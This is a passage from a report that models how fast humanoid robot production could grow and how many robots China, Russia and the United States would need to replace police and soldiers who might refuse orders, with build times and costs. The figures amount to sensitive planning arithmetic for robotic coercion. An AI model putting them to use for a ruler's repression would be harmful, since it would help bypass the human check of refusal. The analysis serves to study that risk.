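The table starts from 60,000 humanoids of all sizes in 2026. Counting only the 15,000 full-size ones would divide every figure by four. None of the three rates covers a failure like Pepper's, in which output stops growing. Simple FPV drones could exceed the fast rate for a year or two.

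The rates also apply only where an industry already exists. China has one, but neither Russia nor the United States could start from close to 60,000. If either had to build its first large robot factories, growth should start about 18 months after the decision to build, roughly the time Ford needed to finish its first bomber at Willow Run.

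## Models of how fast robot production could grow

If AI became able to do most human work, factories could probably build 1.5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year about three years later, and tens of millions a year a few years after that. Market analysts, who seem to assume only gradual progress in AI, mostly expect production of 500,000 to 1.2 million in 2030. These forecasts differ more over when robots will be capable enough for anyone to want millions of them than over how fast factories could build them.

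### Converting car factories

The simplest model calculates robot production from the total weight of cars built each year. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, assumes that robots can already do many physical jobs and estimates how fast factories could supply them. The world builds about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 million tonnes at 1,500 kg each. If a robot weighs 80 kg and converting car factories to make robots loses half their capacity, they could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry might reach that rate in less than five years.

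He expects buyers for that many because robots would be so cheap. In the solar industry, costs fell by about 20% each time production doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, a thousandfold increase in output would cut their price from $100,000 to about $10,000, and running one would eventually cost less than a dollar an hour.

Readers of the essay objected to measuring factories by mass, because a robot has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. Todd agreed that he should have allowed another factor of two, but the correction may need to be larger. At $25,000 each, 90 million cars are worth $2.25 trillion. Humanoids now sell for about $30,000 on average, so an industry producing the same value would make 75 million robots, or 225 million if the price fell to $10,000. Todd's figure could be ten times too high. Even 75 million robots a year would be about 17 for each member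 of China's security forces.

Another reader suggested that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production. That looks too pessimistic if each robot has a 2 kWh battery, because the batteries would take one to two times the world's current output of battery cells, depending on which estimate of that output is correct.

Upkeep is a more serious problem. Todd allows a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance. A reader pointed out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, compared with 45,000 for the average American driver. Such a car would need about 22 times the usual maintenance, which would cost 220% of its price every year. At the same rate, maintaining a $10,000 robot would cost about $2.50 an hour, still far below a wage. But each year's spare parts would cost more than twice as much as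 the robot, and their makers would compete with robot factories for the same gears and motors.

If car factories can't switch to making robots, Todd expects the growth to take much longer. Output was 10,000 robots a year by his figure, and reaching a billion a year from there takes 17 doublings. Output has since risen to about 60,000, so 14 doublings remain, which would take 14 years at one a year. At 30% a year, the rate he treats as a lower bound because many large companies have sustained it, growing from 60,000 to a billion would take 37 years. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make growth two to ten times faster than anything in the past.

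### Kokotajlo's wartime comparison

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that people could be making a billion robots a year in five years, without help from superintelligent AI, if they treated robots as the key to winning a war. He said that American output of combat aircraft had grown about tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year.

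Todd's total requires tenfold growth in all five years, much faster than the pattern he described. Two years of tenfold growth and three of doubling would take 10,000 robots to 8 million. Aircraft production grew more slowly still, by a factor of 45 in the five years to 1944. The same growth would raise humanoid production from today's 60,000 a year to 2.7 million. Todd also doubted that anyone could keep up tenfold growth for five years.

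Kokotajlo's second guess was that robot production would reach a billion a year within about a year if superintelligent AI directed the whole effort and governments waived the usual rules. There is no comparable historical case to test this against. But even Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which was built very quickly, took eight months to go from groundbreaking to trial production, so a year would leave time for little more than one generation of factories built in the ordinary way. For Kokotajlo's guess to be right, the AI would have to find much faster ways of building them.

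### How quickly robots could double their own number

Once robots can build robots and the factories that make them, growth depends on the robot doubling time, the time an automated industry needs to double its number of robots. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) estimates the doubling time for an industry that uses today's machines but has plenty of cheap AI to control them.

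Davidson and Hadshar first estimate how fast factories could make more factories. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note has "billions", evidently by mistake.) If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing could double its capital in about two years. This calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the gains from round-the-clock work to outweigh it. They also assume that AI management would shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

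That last factor is a guess, and without it the estimate stays at about two years. The method also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers, although they would have to grow too.

The second method asks how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself.

| Step | Davidson and Hadshar's value |
|---|---|
| Yearly pay of an American manual worker | $40,000 |
| Gain from working day and night | 3 times |
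| Gain from AI direction | 2 times |
| Value of the robot's work in a year | $240,000 |
| Cost of the robot | $100,000 |
| Time to repay the cost | 5 months |

They then lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, for two reasons. A robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over about ten years, but an industry that doubled every five months would have to pay for new factories almost at once. It would also have to build them in weeks instead of a year or two. Finally, they halve the doubling time because cheap AI would replace engineers and managers, which again gives about a year.

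The five-month figure depends on robots doing much more work than they do now. Hangzhou's traffic robots work up to nine hours a day. A robot that worked nine hours a day at half a person's hourly output would do about $37,000 of work a year and take 2.7 years to pay back a price of $100,000. At today's average price of $30,000, it would take ten months, so a lower price could make up for lower output.

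In a similar calculation, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds that a robot would pay for itself in less than six months, even with running costs of $25,000 a year. Such a high return would attract outside investment, so the number of robots could grow faster than their own earnings could fund, up to the limit of what factories could build. The payback time is therefore a better guide to how much people would want to invest than to how fast factories could respond.

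Forethought calls its note rough and isn't fully consistent about the result. It says in the main text that the first doubling would take "on the order of a year", but ends the appendix with "a few years". One to three years seems a fair reading. Forethought also suggests that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population, as robots became easier to make. Robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks, as those of fruit flies and rats do. A ruler who wanted a robot police force would not need growth that fast, because at one doubling a year, 100,000 robots become 10 million in less than seven years.

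### Growth rates from input-output tables

The most detailed model is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that AGI could also control robots, and that a fully automated economy could then double its physical output about once a year without any new inventions.

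He uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. They show, for instance, how much aluminium goes into each dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

A single imaginary industry shows how such data give a growth rate. Suppose that each dollar of its yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of worn-out equipment, and requires 75 cents' worth of installed machines and buildings. That leaves a surplus of 45 cents. If the industry spends the whole surplus on new machines and buildings, it grows at 45 ÷ 75, or 60% a year:

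**Growth rate = (output − materials − replacement) ÷ capital needed for that output**

With continuous compounding, growth of 60% a year means doubling about every 14 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it makes, and because extra machines are useless without workers to run them. AGI would remove the need for those workers.

With 400 industries, the surplus also has to consist of the right goods, because a builder can't turn spare haircuts into a crane. Binder therefore looks for the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together while supplying everything the others need. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate. In matrix form, where x lists the output of every industry, the condition is:

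**x = Ax + Dx + gKx**

For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials used, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K gives the equipment and buildings needed. The solution gives the growth rate g and the mix of industries that can sustain it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that sets out the method, machinery rises from 1% of output today to 17% and construction rises from 5% to 20%, while making robots accounts for only 1.4%.

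The next table shows how the doubling time lengthens as the calculation includes more costs. Each row adds to the ones above it.

| What the calculation includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 16 months | 12 months |
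| Delays in delivering equipment and finishing buildings | 18 months | 14 months |
| Part of output goes to consumers | 3 years | 26 months |

Binder's series assumes that one $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers. The middle estimate for a Hangzhou traffic robot was 0.3 workers, about thirteen times lower. But the growth rate isn't very sensitive to this number. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much per worker replaced, the doubling time before the later adjustments rises only to 25 months with factories running as they do now. A robot that did a tenth as much work would have a similar effect. The model can't account for a robot that is unable to do some essential task at all.

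The results for other rich countries are similar, with an average of 1.3 years and 1.8 for Germany. They come from a coarser calculation for members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that doesn't include China or Russia. China already devotes more of its output to machinery and construction than the United States does, which should at least shorten its transition.

Energy could slow growth more than metals would. By the time the economy had grown fourfold, it would have used up most of the world's oil. An economy powered by solar panels and batteries would take about 18 months to double, compared with 11 months with cheap fossil fuels. The solar estimate assumes four hours of battery storage. Another reader said this was not nearly enough for a reliable supply, so doubling may take longer.

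Binder also considers what would make growth faster. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, which only human workers need. It also allows older production methods that use more labour and fewer machines, since robot labour would be cheap. For example, a steel mill in 1947 used less capital per tonne than a modern one. With all these changes, the economy could double every four to eight months, though the series describes several of them as very uncertain.

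AI management adds little to growth in this part of Binder's series. Forethought estimated that AI could make whole firms about three times as productive by running them as well as the best firms. In Binder's series, a plant near the top of a typical industry is only about 50% more productive than the average, and AI could copy just a third of what separates good plants from bad ones. The two sources may define productivity differently, but the comparison is a reason to distrust Forethought's shorter doubling times.

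### The first years after capable software

A country could not start doubling its output every year as soon as AGI arrived, because its factories mostly make the wrong things for such fast growth. The second part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how long the transition would take. Under most plausible assumptions, energy production, which the series treats as the best measure of the economy's size, would take four to five years to double for the first time and a little over two years to double again.

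Robots would multiply sooner because so few exist now. In the model, with factories running day and night, the number of robots reaches about 20 million in year four and hundreds of millions by year eight. These figures count robots in existence, whereas the figure in Binder's article, "tens of millions of units within a few years", is for production. The two claims are compatible, because if a population of 20 million doubles in a year, factories must build at least 20 million robots that year.

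Binder and Todd seem to disagree about the value of existing factories. In Binder's model, reusing existing buildings and equipment speeds up the growth of energy production by a few months at most. Most of this capital is housing and shops, and in the model the rest keeps making the goods people consume today, including cars. Todd assumes the car industry can make robots instead. A government could have carmakers build robots for a few years if it were willing to ration new cars and found enough gears and screws.

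*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, is the best check on projections for the early years. In its scenario, robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when Denain and Rivière expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Ordinary managers and workers would then have to expand output without help from superintelligence or self-building robots.

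Denain and Rivière give several reasons this would take time. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited money, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant might take only six to ten months. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The world's entire present supply of precision reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

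The paper concludes that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. The lower range implies that output grows by a factor of 2 to 2.5 each year, and the middle range by a factor of about 3 to 3.7. Even the middle range therefore requires growth at least as fast as that of American aircraft production in its three best years, when output grew by a factor of 2.8 a year.

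Production of four-legged robots would be easier to scale up. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 81,000 of them in 2025, more than the 30,000 to 60,000 guessed earlier from partial sales data. They think 8 to 15 million a year is a reasonable central estimate for the end of 2030. Four-legged robots for patrols that need cameras but no hands may therefore become plentiful before humanoids do.

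### What market analysts expect

The following sales forecasts from banks and research firms don't depend on AI that can do every human job. Smart Analytics Global expects robot shipments to reach half a million by 2030, according to WAM. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), published in April, forecast over 510,000 for 2030, and IDC later raised that to over 750,000. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts 1.2 million in 2030 and 10 million in 2035.

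Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) gives the lowest forecast for the 2030s, just over 700,000 humanoid robots a year by 2035. Bank of America's forecast for that year is 14 times as high, so analysts who all leave out AGI disagree with one another as much as they do with Denain and Rivière.

J.P. Morgan predicts that American factories will make 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids a year by 2030 and about 1.5 million by 2035, according to Shah's *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps*. Makers outside China shipped fewer than 600 in the first half of 2026. Even if all of these came from the United States, American output would have to quadruple every year until 2030 to meet the forecast. But most American makers apart from Tesla are aiming for only 10,000 to 30,000 a year each.

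| Forecast | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 | Yearly growth factor to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, world | 60,000 | 500,000 | – | 1.7 |
| IDC, world | – | over 750,000 | – | 1.9, from 60,000 |
| Bank of America, world | 90,000 | 1.2 million | 10 million | 1.9 |
| Interact Analysis, world | under 100,000 | – | over 700,000 | 1.3 to 2035, from 60,000 |
| J.P. Morgan, United States | about 1,200 at most | 300,000–400,000 | 1.5 million | about 4 |

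All of these growth factors except J.P. Morgan's are below two, which puts them close to those recorded for electric cars. They are reasonable for a new product that gains customers gradually.

Short-range forecasts have been wrong by large factors, and were mostly too low. In January 2026 Morgan Stanley expected Chinese makers to ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It soon doubled the figure to 28,000 and by June had raised it to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). Its forecast for China in 2030 is 446,000. However, Bank of America's forecast of 18,000 shipments worldwide for 2025, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, matches IDC's later count. Makers' own promises are less reliable, as Tesla's missed targets for Optimus show. The American start-up Figure sees a "path to 100,000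 robots" by 2029, according to the IEEE Spectrum article.

The bank is also less optimistic than Todd about costs. It expects the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 in 2030, while yearly shipments rise sixtyfold. That is a fall of about 12% for each doubling of yearly output, compared with Todd's 20%. At the bank's rate, a thousandfold increase in output would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.5, rather than the factor of ten at Todd's rate.

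### Hands, breakdowns and weak links

Sceptics of fast growth often cite the difficulty of making robot hands. Goldman Sachs calls a hand that can match the complexity of human movement one of the most difficult hardware challenges, and J.P. Morgan puts hands first in its list of bottlenecks. Bank of America says developers also lack good data on how to handle objects. More dexterous hands would also slow production. Denain and Rivière note that Tesla's current hands have so many actuators that a robot with similar hands might need three times as many reducers as the simple model in their estimate.

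Binder replies that a robot's intelligence matters more than its fingers. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have only two rigid fingers operated by a cable, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s. Denain and Rivière make a similar point about warehouses and light manufacturing, where good software already lets robots do precise work with simple grippers.

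This is a good answer for factories, where engineers can redesign a task to suit the machine. It is less convincing for policing, because a robot searching a suspect has to handle whatever pockets, zips and struggling arms it encounters. An economy could perhaps make millions of robots with simple grippers without making any that could arrest someone.

The second common objection is that robots are unreliable. Bank of America considers current humanoids too fragile and maintenance-heavy for factories that run day and night. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists sustained uptime as one of four conditions for commercial success. Todd answers that repair shops would become as common as garages. Binder's calculation with tenfold costs suggests that fragile robots would slow growth without stopping it. In both cases, people would still have to do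 the repairs until robots could.

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a more fundamental objection, arguing in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that "weak links" will restrain growth. These are tasks that improve slowly and hold back everything that depends on them, however fast other tasks improve. A robot factory with unlimited motors would still produce nothing if no one could calibrate its grinding machines.

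Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But this assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task. If it takes years to learn, as setting up precision machinery does, labour would run short much sooner. A twentyfold increase on 60,000 humanoids a year is also only 1.2 million, so even on Binder's favourable assumption, a task within robot making that still needed people could limit production early on, unless the industry recruited workers from elsewhere. It probably could, because robot making would employ so few people.

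Some economists disagree with the sceptics. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even if machines did no research. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assess nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks. The easiest to dismiss is that the laws of physics will soon prevent rapid growth, which they rate as very unlikely because the economy is so far from any such limit.

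Governments could also ban robots. Todd accepts that a public backlash could keep robots out of many jobs. Binder thinks a lasting ban would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed robots would become far richer and better armed than its neighbours. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in such a race. A ruler who wants robots to replace his police is unlikely to ban them.

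### When the software becomes capable

The two groups' forecasts differ mainly because they expect software to become capable at different dates. Denain and Rivière assume a breakthrough at the end of 2027, while Bank of America does not, but the forecasts for 2030 are still close. Denain and Rivière's "clearly achievable" range of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year starts only slightly above the bank's 1.2 million. Factories need time to respond, so a breakthrough makes little difference to output in its first year or two.

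The gap widens later. If the breakthrough came in 2030, when the bank expects the world to make 1.2 million humanoids a year, and output then grew as fast as in Denain and Rivière's lower range, it would reach 9 to 18 million a year in 2033. Without a breakthrough, the bank expects 4.5 million. Growing from a larger base would be harder, so the true difference might be smaller. If the breakthrough came only in 2050, these models would add nothing to the market forecasts for the 2030s.

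Binder says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. In his series, he describes the usual economic forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen, and grants that it may be right. Jones and Tonetti's forecast is a partial exception, because they expect weak links to slow growth even as AI automates more tasks.

Current sales support the view that limited software, or at least limited capability, is holding back demand. Few of the humanoids in Counterpoint Research's count went to factories or warehouses, and Interact Analysis sees no large-scale commercial use of humanoids as workers yet.

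The software needed for an industrial boom may also differ from the software needed for police work. The growing economy Binder describes needs robots for construction, machining and assembly, and he notes that its growth doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. The same is true of police officers. Factories could therefore be making millions of robots a year while robots were still almost useless in a riot or an arrest.

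## Fleet estimates for China, Russia and the United States

In a middle case, it would take about 5 million robots to do all the physical work of the police and armed forces in China, and about 2.8 million each in Russia and the United States. The estimates range from about a fifth of these numbers to three times as many. Building China's fleet would take 85 years at the world's present output of humanoids, but six to seven years if output doubled every year. The fleet sizes, dates and fleet costs below are this report's own calculations. They assume the robots have software that can do the work, and most of that software doesn't exist yet.

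### Three cases and one full calculation

The cases differ in how much human work one machine replaces.

| Case | Assumption about each machine | Full-time people it replaces | Machines per job, with a 10% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Works 20 hours a day at a person's hourly output | 4.1 | 0.27 |
| Middle | Works 8.5 hours a day at half a person's hourly output | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| High | Does as well as a Hangzhou traffic robot | 0.3 | 3.7 |

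The high case isn't a ceiling, because for arrests or infantry combat the ratio today is still zero.

The number of jobs comes from the headcounts, minus the estimated 400,000 Chinese and 160,000 Russian police staff whose office work software could do. For all of China's forces, the middle case works out as follows:

1. China has 2,035,000 soldiers, about 625,000 People's Armed Police and 1.8 million regular police, or 4.46 million people.
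2. Without the 400,000 office staff, 4.06 million remain.
3. At 1,760 hours each, they work 7.15 billion hours a year.
4. A machine that runs 8.5 hours a day provides about 3,100 hours a year. At half a person's output, it replaces 1,550 hours of human work.
5. Dividing 7.15 billion by 1,550 gives 4.6 million machines.
6. A 10% reserve raises the fleet to 5.1 million.

The third step is the weakest for soldiers, whose peacetime hours of work are hard to define.

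### Fleets for full and core replacement

Core replacement is based on the number of enforcers a ruler would need, regardless of the size of the present forces. If only the police refuse orders, the table uses 2.2 enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants, as in occupied Germany. If the armed forces also refuse, the ruler loses his reserve against unrest, so the table uses 5.7 per 1,000, as in Punjab. The choice of these two ratios is a judgement. Neither includes the enforcers needed to defend the borders or fight soldiers who mutiny.

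| Millions | Jobs to fill | Low fleet | Middle fleet | High fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full replacement** | | | | |
| China, police | 1.40 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| China, all forces | 4.06 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 15 |
| Russia, police | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| Russia, all forces | 2.27 | 0.60 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| United States, police | 0.93 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| United States, all forces | 2.25 | 0.60 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
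| **Core replacement** | | | | |
| China, police refuse | 3.1 | 0.82 | 3.9 | 11 |
| China, all forces refuse | 8.0 | 2.1 | 10 | 29 |
| Russia, police refuse | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Russia, all forces refuse | 0.83 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| United States, police refuse | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 2.8 |
| United States, all forces refuse | 1.95 | 0.52 | 2.4 | 7.1 |

If all forces refused, core replacement would take well under half as many machines as full replacement in Russia, but only about a seventh fewer in the United States. In China it would take twice as many, because China has so few regular police for its population. The smaller figures for full replacement are more suitable for China if the public would obey robots as readily as it obeys officers.

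A ruler could also try to hold only the capital. That would take about 550,000 machines in Beijing, 330,000 in Moscow and 150,000 in the Washington area, assuming 20 enforcers per 1,000 residents and the middle ratio of machines to jobs.

The low figures for core replacement are probably too low for a crisis. On an ordinary day, 3.1 million enforcers working in shifts keep about 620,000 people on duty, and 820,000 robots running 20 hours a day can match that. In a riot, though, commanders can cancel leave and might put half of their people, or 1.5 million, on the streets. The robots already run 20 hours a day, so they have almost no spare capacity, and deploying all 820,000 at once would provide little more than half that number.

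### How long the fleets would take to build

The next table assumes that China's government receives every humanoid the world makes, starting with 60,000 in the first year, which is the present annual rate. Production then grows at a slow, middle or fast rate drawn from past industries. In the slow case it grows by 50% a year. In the middle case it doubles each year for five years, and in the fast case it triples each year for three years, before growth in both slows to 50% a year. The last column starts from 15,000 because only about a quarter of today's humanoids may be full-size.

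| Growth of output | China's police, 1.8 million | All China's forces, 5.1 million | All forces, full-size robots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 85 years | 340 years |
| Slow | 6.8 years | 9.3 years | nearly 13 years |
| Middle | 4.9 years | 6.5 years | 9.3 years |
| Fast | 3.6 years | 5.1 years | 7.8 years |
| Tenfold every year | 2.4 years | 2.9 years | 3.5 years |

The table includes tenfold growth only for comparison, since none of the industries examined earlier kept it up for three years. The starting point matters much less than the growth rate. ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reports a forecast by the data firm GGII that Chinese output could reach 200,000 robots this year. If output then stayed flat, building China's fleet would still take 25 years.

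Demand from other customers would not delay the state very much. If it received only half of the output, it would have 5.1 million robots in 7.8 years instead of 6.5 at the middle rate. These times also ignore wear, which would lengthen the slow schedule most because its first robots would wear out before the last ones arrived.

The United States would take longer because it has almost no humanoid industry to expand. Suppose the first large factories took 18 months to open and made 30,000 robots in their first year, about what one of the more ambitious American makers is aiming for. Building 2.8 million would then take about seven years at the fast rate, eight at the middle rate and eleven at the slow rate.

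Russia would have to buy its robots to get a fleet about as quickly. If China's output grew at the middle rate and China sold Russia a quarter of it, Russia would have 2.8 million robots in about eight years. Without Chinese parts, Russia would never finish the fleet.

A mixed fleet would be ready sooner, because wheeled or four-legged robots are easier to make and could do much of the watching, warning and directing.

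### The fleet compared with the car industry

At 80 kg each, 5.1 million robots weigh about 410,000 tonnes. That is 0.3% of the mass of all the cars made worldwide in a year, or 0.6% if converting car factories wastes half of their capacity, as Todd assumes. But at today's average price of about $30,000 each, the robots would cost as much as 7% of the world's new cars.

Carmakers' suppliers have already started making robot parts. Guo Tao, a researcher quoted by ECNS, says that more than half of a humanoid's core components can come from electric-car makers' existing suppliers. Shuanglin, which makes motors for adjusting car seats, has started producing planetary roller screws because both products need precise threads and gears. If many such firms follow, the shortage of screws may end sooner than one would expect from the small number of specialist makers. Guo's estimate doesn't cover how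 much these suppliers could produce if someone ordered parts for millions of robots at once.

If its robots lasted five years, China would have to replace a million of them a year, 17 times the world's present output. Todd assumes that a robot working day and night lasts three years, which would raise the number to 1.7 million a year.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table varies one input at a time for all of China's forces. In the starting case, China builds a fleet of 5.1 million machines over five years, each machine lasts five years, and 5% of the fleet is lost to attrition each year. Factories have to deliver 2.3 million machines a year by the end of the build-up.

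| Input | Range tested | Machines needed each year | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition | 5% a year, up to an average life of three months as in a war | 2.3–21 million | 9 |
| Uptime | 20 hours a day, down to 3 | 1.0–6.5 million | 7 |
| Output per hour | Equal to a person's, down to a sixth | 1.1–6.7 million | 6 |
| Share of tasks | 20% of the work, up to all of it | 0.5–2.3 million | 5 |
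| Service life | 10 years, down to 2 | 1.8–3.8 million | 2 |
| Number of jobs | Twice as many office staff, up to one auxiliary per officer | 2.1–3.3 million | 1.6 |
| Support staff | One per ten working machines, up to 4.5 per machine | No change | 1 |

Attrition ranks first among the factors only because its range includes war. If opponents destroyed a quarter of the fleet every year, which would be very violent for peacetime, required production would rise only to 3.3 million robots a year. For a ruler who faces unarmed opponents, uptime and output per hour matter most.

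Uptime and output per hour could both become clearer fairly soon. The available figures for Hangzhou's police robots are consistent with anything from three to nine hours a day, and the police could resolve much of that uncertainty by publishing a log of each robot's hours. Output per hour is harder to measure, and it is still zero for some tasks, such as searching a suspect.

The share of tasks given to machines differs from the other inputs because lowering it leaves work to people, who can refuse to do it. If machines do a fifth of the work, the fleet shrinks to about a million, but people still do the other four fifths.

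Errors in the assumed working hours and hourly output can also multiply. If a machine worked three hours a day and did a quarter of a person's work per hour, China would need 29 million machines rather than 5.1 million. The number of jobs has a fairly small effect on the estimate, so a year of accurate records from one city's robots would improve it more than an exact count of China's police auxiliaries.

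### The people who would still be needed

The number of support staff determines how many people could still stop the machines. If one person on duty looks after ten working machines, China's fleet would need about 800,000 support staff at the middle estimate. If each machine instead needs 400 hours of support work a year, as estimated for the Hangzhou robots, the same fleet would need 1.2 million. Russia and the United States would each need between 450,000 and 650,000.

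China would therefore need roughly a million people in place of about 4.1 million. That is still half the size of its present army. A ruler could choose these people for loyalty, but from a smaller pool, because repairing robots takes more training than standing guard.

At the Ukrainian ratio of 4.5 people per robot, China's fleet would need 23 million support staff, five times as many people as its security forces employ now. A fleet that size would make sense only if machines did most of the driving, repair and supply.

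If robots could also repair and charge one another, the human staff might shrink to a few thousand people who write the software, approve updates and give orders. A group that small would be easier to watch and reward than an army, but each member would have much more power to sabotage the fleet than a soldier has to sabotage a regiment.

### What robots cost

Prices range widely because "humanoid" covers everything from toys to full-size machines. ECNS reports that in 2026 Noetix sold a small consumer model for 9,998 yuan, about $1,500, and Unitree offered its R1 from 26,900 yuan, about $4,000. Binder puts the price of Unitree's child-sized G1 at about $13,500. Bae, in *작년 전 세계 휴머노이드 로봇 출하량 1만3천대...중국 기업 비중이 가장 높아*, reports that a small AgiBot model is priced at $14,000 and that Elon Musk has suggested a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for Tesla's Optimus, which isn't yet in mass production.

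Robots for serious work cost more. Leju's Kuavo series sold for an average of 308,100 yuan, or $45,000, in 2025, and UBTECH received about $96,000 for each full-size robot in the first half of 2026. One industrial model, Astribot's T1, starts at 89,900 yuan, or $13,000, so the price gap may be closing.

An average price of $30,000 per robot is consistent with figures for AgiBot, the largest maker. AgiBot had revenue of nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 robots, according to Global Times. That is about $31,000 per robot, although some of the revenue may come from services.

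The recent fall in prices is a poor guide to how much cheaper robots will become. Unitree's average selling price fell by 72% between 2023 and the first three quarters of 2025, from 593,000 to 167,000 yuan. Its average production cost fell by only 15%, from 73,200 to 62,200 yuan, or about $9,000. Most of the fall in price must have come from lower margins and a shift towards cheaper models. Both have limits, and Unitree can't sell at a loss indefinitely.

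Four-legged robots are much cheaper. A buyer quoted in Global Times' *Falling prices, broad use scenarios fuel Chinese adoption of humanoid robots* says the price of entry-level robot dogs has fallen from 60,000–80,000 yuan a few years ago to just over 10,000 yuan. A police force would need sturdier models with better sensors, and many tasks would also require an arm.

### What the three states spend

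China's defence budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, or $276.9 billion (Zhao, 2026, *Defense budget pegged at 1.91t yuan, up 7%*). Actual spending is probably higher. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* reports that leading unofficial estimates exceed the official figure by 30–40%, and that one recent study, which adjusts for China's lower prices, estimates about twice the official figure.

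Local governments pay for most Chinese policing. The central government spent 243.8 billion yuan (about $35 billion) on public security in 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026). All levels of government spent 1.44 trillion yuan (about $214 billion) in 2022, 86% of it from local governments. Of this total, which includes courts and prosecutors, the regular police received 833 billion yuan. A national robot police force would therefore need either money from local governments or a very large new item in the central budget.

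Russia planned to spend 12.93 trillion roubles on defence in 2026. With the police, the National Guard and the secret services, the total came to 16.84 trillion, or 38% of the federal budget, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly 40% of Russian budget earmarked for military and police* (2025). Online.UA's *War budget. Russia to spend almost $167 billion on army in 2026* converts these sums to $166.8 billion and $217.2 billion. The difference of about $50 billion pays for prisons as well as the police and security services.

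Russian plans tend to underestimate the cost of the war. Cooper (2026), in *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War*, estimates military spending in 2025 at about 16 trillion roubles, or 7.5% of GDP. The government has raised planned defence spending for 2027 from 13.5 to 17.1 trillion roubles, about $203 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Raises 2027 Military Spending by 27%, Budget Documents Show* (2026). The increase alone would buy 1.4 million robots at $30,000 each, or half of Russia's middle fleet, if Russia did not already need the money for the war.

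The United States authorised $883.7 billion for defence in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CSIS. State and local governments spent $186 billion on police in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *Government consumption expenditures and gross investments* (2025). Semler's *Did we defund the police?* uses Census data that put the total at $140 billion in 2022, when the BEA figure was $169 billion. For comparison with China's broader category, the BEA puts all American spending on public order and safety, including courts, prisons and fire services, at $550 billion.

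### Can they afford it?

The next table compares the price of the middle fleet for all forces with a year's spending on defence and police. It uses the latest figure for each item, so the years differ. China's total includes courts and prosecutors.

| Country | Fleet | Cost at $30,000 each | Cost at $96,000 each | Yearly defence and police spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.1 million | $150 billion | $490 billion | $490 billion |
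| Russia | 2.8 million | $85 billion | $270 billion | $217 billion |
| United States | 2.8 million | $85 billion | $270 billion | $1,070 billion |

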